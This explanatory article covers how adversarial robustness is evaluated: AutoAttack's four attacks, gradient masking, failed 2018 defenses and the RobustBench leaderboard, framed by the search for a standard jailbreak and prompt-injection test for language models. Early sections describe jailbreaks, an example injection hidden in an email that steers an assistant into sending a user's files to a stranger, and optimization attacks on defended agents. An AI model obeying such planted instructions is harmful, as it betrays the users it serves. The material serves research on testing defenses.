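# AutoAttack and the search for a standard jailbreak test for language models

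## What does it mean to test a defense, and why is it easy to get wrong?

AutoAttack is a set of four algorithms that search for ways to fool an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck". Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), and it became the usual test of whether a classifier withstands deliberate attack. People also attack language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, but Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues note in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) that no test for these models is as well established.

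Such a test is hard to build for either kind of model, partly for a logical reason. A defender wants to know that no attack works, but a test can only show that certain attacks, run in a certain way, failed.

### The attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. Better models are still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a technique from 2016 to fool commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their attempts to make six such models misidentify people or let forbidden images through succeeded between 22% and 100%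 of the time.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for example by disguising a request for instructions to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. An email that an assistant is asked to summarize might, for example, contain a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as defeating the intentions of the model's designer and a prompt injection as defeating those of its user.

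### Threat models

Saying that a defense works means little without specifying the attacker. This specification is called a threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the most common threat model for images, the attacker tries to cause any wrong label and may change every pixel by at most 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

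A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, sometimes with probabilities and sometimes just the final label or text. Carlini and colleagues hold that tests should assume even a black-box attacker knows how the defense works. They take this principle from cryptography, where a system may rely on a secret key but should not rely on a secret design.

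The threat model also limits what the attacker can do. Beating a defense with changes of 20/255 may teach the attacker something useful, but it doesn't refute a claim that the defense handles changes of up to 8/255. Without a stated threat model, there is no definite claim to refute.

### What a score can and cannot show

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it generally infeasible at any useful size. Researchers therefore estimate it by running an attack and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

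Suppose that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and an attack then fools it on 300 of those. That leaves 600 correct, for a measured robust accuracy of 60%. The 300 failures are certain, since anyone can confirm them by running the classifier on the altered images. The 600 successes are less certain, because the attack may have missed permitted changes that would fool the classifier. A better attack could find those changes and lower the score, but no attack could undo the failures already found. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and any error makes the defense look stronger than it is.

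For the same reason, evaluators should combine attacks image by image. Two attacks that each fool the classifier on 300 images might together fool it on 600 if they succeed on different ones. Reporting only the better attack's average would then miss half of the classifier's failures.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) named the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity". A model is obscure to an attack if it has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. Nobody can tell an obscure model from a robust one by the score alone. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues note that these bounds are often far below the true value, especially for models not trained with certification in mind.

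Work on language models usually reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the harmful output. This rate is a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve. If an attack succeeds on 30 requests out of 100, a stronger attack might also succeed on some of the other 70. Zhang and colleagues describe their own success rates as lower bounds because a real attacker could keep trying new images until one worked. The bound depends on correct scoring, and Limbach and colleagues found that automated judges can overstate the rate by up to 213%.

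A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works, but it is easy to report as a success. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to resist prompt injection and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the emails and documents an agent reads. On one model, the success rate of the benchmark's stored attacks fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried a program that improves its injections by trial and error against the defended model. For most combinations of model and defense, the program never found a first successful injection to build on. Dhouib and colleagues wrote that a failed optimization run is no evidence of robustness, and limited their claims to the stored attacks.

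### Stored attacks, fixed searches and adaptive attacks

When researchers say that they attacked a defense, they may have done any of three rather different things.

The easiest test is to replay a static test set, a stored list of attack inputs that stays the same for every model, such as the one that comes with AgentDojo. A good result shows that the model resists those inputs, many of which worked on some earlier model when they were published, but it may not show that the defense did anything. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of defenses against prompt injection, a static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense in place, so almost any defense added to that model would look excellent.

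A fixed attack algorithm computes new inputs for each model instead of reusing a stored list, but its settings and search method stay the same whatever the defense. AutoAttack is a set of four such algorithms. Croce and Hein kept its settings constant across datasets and models and did not tailor it to particular defenses. They proposed it as the minimal test for any new defense and did not claim it was the strongest attack possible. AutoAttack still counts as fixed even though part of it adjusts its step size during the search, because that adjustment depends on the search's progress and not on information about how the defense works.

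To make an adaptive attack, someone studies how a defense works, guesses why existing attacks might fail against it, and designs or changes an attack accordingly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that this must happen after the defense is complete, with only the threat model restricting the attacker. Running the best published attacks at their default settings is not an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that those attacks have a good chance of working badly against a new defense because people tuned them against earlier ones.

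Researchers use "adaptive" inconsistently, which causes much confusion. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) applies the word to automated procedures that revise an injection according to the target's responses. Against defenses that stored attacks rarely broke, these procedures reached success rates of up to 50%, although that figure comes from 40 cases picked for their vulnerability and probably overstates how well the attacks work. This is plainly a harder test than replaying a list of stored attacks. Under Athalye and colleagues' definition, however, such a procedure is still a fixed attack algorithm until someone changes it with the defense in mind. Limbach and colleagues call an attack "adapting" if it uses feedback from its target, and reserve "adaptive" for attacks that people design by hand against one defense. Nasr and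 colleagues also do not call generic optimizers adaptive when they are run on small budgets.

If a classifier keeps 60% of its accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong general-purpose search has failed on the images that the classifier still gets right. That result alone doesn't show whether a person who had studied the defense would also fail.

### Gradient masking and the defenses of 2018

Vision researchers learned to care about that further question after a series of defenses failed. One early defense, defensive distillation, trained a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, and cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it on every image. A year later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini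 and Wagner, 2017) showed how to get past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Many of these failures had a common cause, gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradient useless to an attack. The standard attack on an image classifier, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient to find the small change that most increases the model's error, makes that change, brings the image back within the permitted range if necessary, and repeats. If a defense rounds pixel values before classifying them, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose the next change. The classifier then scores well even though the defense has removed none of the images that would fool it.

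Papernot and colleagues (2016) described this weakness and a way around it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. An attacker can train a substitute model that has usable gradients, build adversarial examples on it, and use them against the real target. Against one defense, this worked up to 71.25% of the time.

A study by Athalye and colleagues turned these incidents into a recognized crisis. They examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, whose papers all argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the study calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defense's design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model its designers had chosen.

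The repairs were often simple once someone had seen what blocked the gradient:

- Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, and no useful gradient passes through that step. Athalye and colleagues ran the defense as normal but used a smooth approximation of the encoding when they computed gradients. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%.
- Another defense resized and padded each image at random, so that a gradient computed for one random draw misled the attacker on the next. Averaging over many draws took accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The designers had considered a stronger attack of this sort and dismissed it as computationally impossible.
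- PixelDefend cleaned images with a generative model before classifying them, a computation so long that gradients faded away inside it. An approximation again got through, and accuracy dropped from 46% to 9%. Uesato and colleagues, working separately, pushed it below 10% with a search that needs no gradients from the model.

The designers' own results for thermometer encoding already showed signs that their white-box attack was not working properly. It left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples transferred from a different model cut it to 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack. A one-step attack may beat one that takes many steps, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. The clearest sign is that an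 attack with no limit on how far it may change the image still fails on some images, which should be impossible.

The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a problem with two nested parts:

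min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image with correct label y, S for the set of permitted changes, and L for the model's error. The inner part uses PGD to search for the most damaging permitted change δ, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the resulting model kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks its designers tried. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claim.

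Because of bad tests, anyone comparing published numbers in early 2018 would have wrongly ranked that 46% well below the 80% of thermometer encoding. The thermometer encoding model was also adversarially trained, but against an attack that its own encoding had weakened, and it ended up less robust than a model that used adversarial training alone.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke thirteen defenses, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein (2020) also saw that researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could still get the evaluation wrong. They proposed an automatic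 procedure with nothing for the designer of a defense to tune.

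## How does AutoAttack work?

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the classifier as failing on that image if any of them fools it. Two are repaired versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that nearly everyone used at the time. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, work on different principles. Croce and Hein had already published both, FAB by themselves and Square Attack with two colleagues.

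### PGD and its two faults

PGD tries to raise the loss, the number that measures the model's error, one step at a time:

x(k+1) = P( x(k) + η · sign(∇L(x(k))) )

Here x(k) is the image after k steps, η is the step size, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The projection P keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, where ε is the threat model's limit, such as 8/255. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full step. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points and keep the best result.

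Mądry and colleagues had given people a reason to trust PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only the gradient would do much better, which would make PGD a "universal" test of robustness to such attacks. However, their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and people later used PGD to test many defenses of other kinds.

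Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to two habits in how people ran it, one of which was keeping the step size fixed. In their comparison, increasing the step size from ε/10 to 2ε weakened PGD against a model by Shafahi and colleagues, raising the model's measured robust accuracy from 44.45% to 48.83%. The same change strengthened PGD against a model by Zhang and Wang, lowering its accuracy from 67.38% to 57.31%. No single step size was right for both models, and people testing their own defense have little incentive to look for the one that makes it look worst. Extra computation doesn't make up for a bad choice, because the loss usually levels off after a few iterations. A test with 1,000 iterations may be hardly stronger than one with 50.

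The other habit was using the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers. This loss depends on the scale of the scores, even though the scale doesn't affect the classifier's decisions. On some models, this dependence stops PGD from moving at all.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD is the repair for the step size. It leaves one number to choose, the total number of iterations, which AutoAttack sets at 100.

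Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step from the current image x(k) to a provisional image z(k+1). Auto-PGD then mixes this step with the previous one:

x(k+1) = P( x(k) + 0.75 · (z(k+1) − x(k)) + 0.25 · (x(k) − x(k−1)) )

The second term, called momentum, carries part of the last move into the next. This matters most early in the search, when the steps are very large. The starting step is 2ε, which can move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. With ε at 8/255, that is 16 brightness levels.

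From there the step size can only shrink, and only at certain checkpoints. Croce and Hein place the first checkpoint after 22% of the iterations. Each later gap is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

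- The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

Suppose the loss rose on 15 of the first 22 steps. That is 68%, which is below the 75% threshold, so the step size drops from 16 brightness levels to 8. The condition about the best loss detects when the search is cycling. The loss may then rise on most steps but fall sharply on the others, which passes the 75% test without improving on the best loss so far.

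Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to search around that image. The long first stretch explores the whole permitted range, and the shorter ones refine what it found. If the step size halves at all eight checkpoints, it ends at a sixteenth of a brightness level.

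Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes each, on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. This is a demanding comparison, since a real tester would not know which of the six to pick. But the average gain was modest. The version of PGD that won most often left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to the new loss described below lowered the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

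Auto-PGD did worse mainly on models with gradient masking, where PGD with a large fixed step of 2ε did best. Croce and Hein suggest that this step size effectively makes PGD an informed random search, which can still work when the gradient is unreliable.

### The DLR loss

To see what goes wrong with cross-entropy, take a classifier with three classes that gives an image the scores 10, 8 and 3, where the correct class has the 10. These raw scores are called logits. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, here about 88.0%, 11.9% and 0.1%. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits z:

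∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

In the example, the weights are about −0.12, 0.119 and 0.001, so PGD lowers the correct class's score and raises the runner-up's, as it should.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives 1,000, 800 and 300. The classifier still makes the same decision on every image, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of the runner-up is now about e^(−200), or roughly 10^(−87). Computers usually run neural networks in single precision, where the smallest positive number is around 10^(−45). The runner-up's probability therefore rounds to zero, that of the correct class rounds to one, and all three weights become zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged, however many iterations it runs.

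Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again. Without that fix, even Auto-PGD with cross-entropy only reduced the model's accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. All four attacks together reduced it to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein's replacement is the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss:

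DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

In the numerator, z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the other two classes have 8 and 3, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3), or −2/7. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/700, which is still −2/7. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula contains only differences. Neither change affects the classifier's decision. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong.

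An older loss from Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of DLR. It avoids the exponentials that cause the rounding problem, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests across models and PGD variants, the older loss left robust accuracy as much as 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. The two losses did about equally well on average, so the reason to prefer DLR is that it fails badly less often.

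AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_1st − (z_3rd + z_4th)/2)

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class in third place. With the old denominator, the loss in the example would be −(10 − 3)/(10 − 3), which is −1 whatever the logits are, so there would be no gradient to follow. Auto-PGD runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Although each run targets one class, the attack succeeds if the image ends up in any wrong class. Croce and Hein compared the targeted and untargeted versions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set of small images with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes). The targeted version did better in 35 of 36 comparisons.

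### FAB: the nearest mistake

PGD looks for any adversarial example within a distance ε of the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the adversarial example nearest to the original image, even if it is farther away than ε. AutoAttack counts FAB as successful only if the example it finds is within ε.

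The attack works with the decision boundary, the surface at which the classifier's decision changes. Close to any given image, FAB treats this surface as flat. The estimated distance from the current image to the boundary with a wrong class l is then

|z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖

or the gap between the two scores divided by how fast that gap changes. An earlier attack called DeepFool moved straight to the nearest such boundary and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. It was fast, but it often ended up farther from the original image than necessary. FAB adds several steps to correct this:

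1. It finds the closest point on the flattened boundary to the current image, and also the closest point to the original image. The next image is a weighted average of the two, which keeps the search from drifting away.
2. It overshoots slightly, by 5% on small images, to get across the real boundary, which is curved.
3. Once across, it records the adversarial example if it is the closest so far, moves a tenth of the way back toward the original image, and starts again from there.
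4. After the last iteration, it searches briefly along the line between the original image and the best adversarial example for a point that is closer still.

FAB has no step size that someone could set badly. The scale of the logits does not matter either, because multiplying them by 100 multiplies both the top and the bottom of the distance formula by 100. The attack needs only the direction of the gradient, so very small gradients still work as long as they point the right way. FAB returns a distance, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every value of ε, while PGD would need a new run for each.

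The basic version calculates a separate gradient for every class, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers one boundary at a time, again for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

### Square Attack: no gradient at all

FAB still fails if the gradient doesn't point in a useful direction. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by not using gradients. It is based on random search, a method from the 1960s that tries a random change and keeps it only if it helps. The attack needs only the classifier's scores, which makes it a black-box attack.

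Square Attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which changes every color channel by +ε or −ε. On one standard ImageNet network, these stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. Each iteration then picks a square at a random position and changes all of it by +ε or −ε, choosing the sign at random for each color channel. The attack keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares get smaller on a schedule set in advance. In AutoAttack, the first square covers 80% of the image and the attack has 5,000 queries, so on the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10 the side of the square goes from 29 pixels down to 4.

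The shape matters because most image classifiers begin with small square filters that slide across the picture. For a fixed number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions, so it can change the filters' output the most. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved the geometric part of this claim and tested the rest on an ImageNet network. The attack took 73 queries on average when it changed squares with one sign per color, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random, each with its own sign.

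Square Attack is most useful on models with misleading gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained a model on MNIST's handwritten digits to resist attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with a limit on the total size of the change instead, a setting in which PGD was known to struggle against this model. The model's accuracy was 69.2% after a single run of PGD, 36.0% after 100 restarts of PGD, and 2.4% after one run of Square Attack.

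### Why one success is enough

The four attacks run in a fixed order: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, targeted FAB, and Square Attack (Melis, Scionis et al., *Less is more?*, 2025). Each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This saves time without changing the result, since one adversarial example is enough to show that the classifier is not robust on that image.

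Averaging over the four attacks would be badly misleading, as some results from the 2020 evaluation show. The figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, with ε at or very near 8/255.

| Defense | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry et al.) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
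| Preset centers (Pang et al.) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-Winners-Take-All (Xiao et al.) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the adversarially trained model, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is less effective. This is normal for a CIFAR-10 model with usable gradients.

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang et al., 2019) introduced the defense in the middle row. It replaces the usual training loss with one that pulls the network's internal representation of each image toward a preset center for its class. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely reduced the resulting model's accuracy, while Auto-PGD with DLR fooled it on every image. Croce and Hein had already shown in their work on FAB that the scale of the logits caused the cross-entropy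 attack's failure. Ordinary PGD left the model with 90.2% accuracy, but when they divided its logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with a better step size. Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy worked poorly for attacking this model, so they adapted their attack to the defense by running PGD on their own loss. They measured 31.4% accuracy, which was still 31 points too high.

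In the bottom row, FAB found no adversarial examples, so its 79.28% is the same as the model's accuracy with no attack. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) designed this model, in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, to make gradients useless. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. As Tramèr and colleagues explain, even a tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the next. This makes FAB's flat approximation of the boundary worthless. Square Attack, which never uses the gradient, reduced the model's accuracy to 20.44%. Other attacks broke some of the images it had missed, which lowered the final figure to 18.50%.

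Even that figure was too high. Accuracy on 500 of the images fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run. They reported this in an appendix on failure cases.

Testing most models doesn't require all four attacks. Melis and colleagues found that on a strong adversarially trained model, the first attack succeeded on 28.6% of 1,000 images and the second raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack added nothing, yet they increased the running time from 556 seconds to 2,449. On Xiao and colleagues' defense, by contrast, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two versions of Auto-PGD on standard models, and the full set when the tester suspects gradient masking. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it brings back a judgment that AutoAttack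 was supposed to remove, and the designers of a defense are often the last to suspect gradient masking in it.

### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image. The models came from recent papers, mostly published at leading conferences, and covered the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Croce and Hein used the original networks where they could and otherwise retrained them from the designers' code.

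AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. In the worst case, an MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from a published 64.25% to zero. The one exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, who had tested it far more heavily than most, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. They had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack measured 52.84% with much less computation.

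The corrections also changed the ranking of defenses. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published robust accuracy, 68.7% and 66.9%, scored 36.45% and 26.93% under AutoAttack and ranked 17th and 22nd. Both scored well below the older adversarially trained model in the table above, which they had seemed to beat by about 20 points. The top-ranked models used variants of adversarial training, several with additional training data.

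The targeted DLR attack was the most effective overall. On its own it beat the published figure for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was also the most dependable, falling no more than 12 points short of the best of the four attacks on any model, while each of the others fell at least 59 points short on at least one model. On all nine MNIST models, however, Square Attack gave the best result, even though it uses the least information about its target.

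These results show that nearly all the published robustness figures were too high. AutoAttack's own figures may also be too high, since they are upper bounds too. We can check this for one model, the most robust MNIST classifier in the study. It came with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so AutoAttack's figure was at most 0.64 points too high. Few models come with such a tight proof, and those that do aren't typical.

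The sample also lacks defenses from several research groups that didn't answer Croce and Hein's requests or couldn't supply a model or code. It's hard to say which way this biases the results, though I don't expect the missing defenses to be the strongest ones.

### Randomized defenses

Some defenses add a random element to the classifier, so it may get an image right on one run and wrong on the next. Croce and Hein had to change AutoAttack to test these. At every step, Auto-PGD averaged 20 computations of the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had done against random resizing. Square Attack kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the classifier, and was limited to 1,000 iterations because each now took much more computation. They mostly left out FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where even a slight random variation can make the attack fail.

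In nine tests on models from three papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was always lower than the published figure. The gap was more than 10 points in seven tests, and more than 25 in three of those. For one model by Grathwohl and colleagues, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

The cross-entropy loss gave the best results here, although it is unreliable on deterministic models. Croce and Hein's explanation is that increasing this loss keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class, even after the classifier has made a mistake. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run, but one that the classifier gets confidently wrong will probably stay wrong.

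Scoring is also harder when outputs vary. Croce and Hein averaged accuracy over five runs, but the public software evaluates an image once to decide whether it is adversarial. In *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the code, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say this single evaluation is why AutoAttack underperforms on random models.

### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call their attacks parameter-free because they fixed the parameters in advance, so anyone testing a deterministic model supplies only the classifier and the threat model. The fixed values include a momentum of 0.75, a starting step of 2ε, eight checkpoints, nine target classes, 100 iterations, and 5,000 queries.

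Before AutoAttack, a defense's designers usually chose the step size, loss and number of restarts for the attack used to test it, and even honest designers stood to gain from a weak attack. AutoAttack is useful partly because its fixed settings take this choice away from them. The fixed settings also let researchers focus on other questions. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, adopts AutoAttack as an established standard so that it can concentrate on how a network's architecture affects its robustness.

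AutoAttack's fixed values reflect what worked on the models of the time. Croce and Hein chose the targeted attacks because they did better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The untargeted ones were usually better on MNIST, but Croce and Hein left Square Attack to make up the difference there. AutoAttack is therefore tuned to a whole population of defenses, though not to any one of them. It will probably give a fair test to a new defense that resembles the old ones, but it may not if the defense fails in some new way. That is a good reason to treat AutoAttack as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein propose.

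Users can also change AutoAttack's settings, and because a full run is slow, researchers look for ways to save time. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses plain PGD for the repeated checks during training and saves AutoAttack for the finished models, which makes the final evaluation no less rigorous. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) changes the test itself. It drops FAB as too weak to matter, cuts the iterations from 100 to 40, and tests on a quarter of the images. The stated reason is that vulnerable images usually break within a few steps and robust ones rarely break with more. This is plausible for ordinary adversarially trained models, and comparisons within the study remain fair because every model gets the same test. But a weaker attack tends to give a higher robust accuracy, so these results shouldn't be compared with those from the full test.

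## How did RobustBench make AutoAttack the norm?

AutoAttack gave researchers a common attack, but their results still weren't comparable if they tested on different images, allowed different changes to them or shortened the attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, fixes these choices for everyone. It ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, with AutoAttack as its standard test. Its eight creators include both designers of AutoAttack, and several later worked on JailbreakBench, a similar project for language models.

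### How the leaderboard works

Each ranking fixes a dataset and a threat model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255. On ImageNet the limit is 4/255, and RobustBench tests every model on the same 5,000 images because the full validation set of 50,000 would take too long. A second CIFAR-10 ranking limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. RobustBench also ranks models by their average accuracy on images with fog, blur and other ordinary damage, with no attacker involved.

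To enter a model on the RobustBench leaderboard, its designers must publish a paper about it and share the checkpoint, the file that holds the trained weights. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. Designers who haven't shared a checkpoint can get a temporary entry by running AutoAttack themselves, but the leaderboard marks the result as unverified and the maintainers may delete it later. Designers already couldn't choose the step size or loss in AutoAttack, and having the maintainers run it also stops designers from running it badly.

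The full test is slow but repeatable. Testing one CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. Croce and colleagues ran the test four times on each of four models, with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was below 0.02 points for every model.

The leaderboard has a column for the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack result. Anyone can submit an attack on a listed model, and if it lowers the accuracy, the new figure goes in this column. Every measured figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lowest one is the best estimate, and the leaderboard ranks models by it. Croce and colleagues also promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning did consistently better with a similar amount of computation.

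By 2021 the leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations, and researchers could load over 80 public models with two lines of code. This gave people who design attacks more models to test them on. They had often used the same two well-known defenses. On one of these, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the best attack beat the second-best by only 0.03 points, so a test on that model alone could hardly show which attack was better.

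### DEEPSEC and RobustML

Before RobustBench, Ling and colleagues had built DEEPSEC, a shared benchmark that ran many attacks against many defenses. Croce and colleagues repeat three criticisms that Nicholas Carlini made of DEEPSEC: it averaged a defense's results over the attacks, tested defenses under threat models that their designers had not trained them for, and allowed excessively large changes to the images.

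Averaging results across attacks could by itself make a ranking misleading. AutoAttack fooled Pang and colleagues' preset-centers model on every image, yet the model would score 31.3% if a tester averaged its results under the four attacks. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average further.

The website RobustML collected claims about defenses together with outsiders' attempts to refute them. It ran no baseline attack of its own, so a claim was tested only if someone volunteered to design an attack. According to Croce and colleagues, too few people did, and the site stopped giving a full picture of the field.

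Other projects had different weaknesses. Two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, could compare only the defenses that existed by their deadlines. Another leaderboard used RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's final label, and its figures tended to be even higher than the defenses' designers had published. RobustBench avoided most of these problems by running one strong attack on every entry and letting experts improve on it. Even entries that no expert examines get a reasonably demanding test, which RobustML could not offer.

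### The three exclusions

RobustBench does not accept every classifier. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds:

- **Classifiers with zero gradients.** Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses that failed in 2018, is an example. Attacks that do without gradients are usually weaker, and someone has to choose a suitable smooth approximation for each defense, which is hard to standardize.
- **Randomized classifiers.** Tramèr and colleagues showed that averaging the gradient over many runs may not be enough to test these. It is also less clear what robust accuracy means when a model's answers vary.
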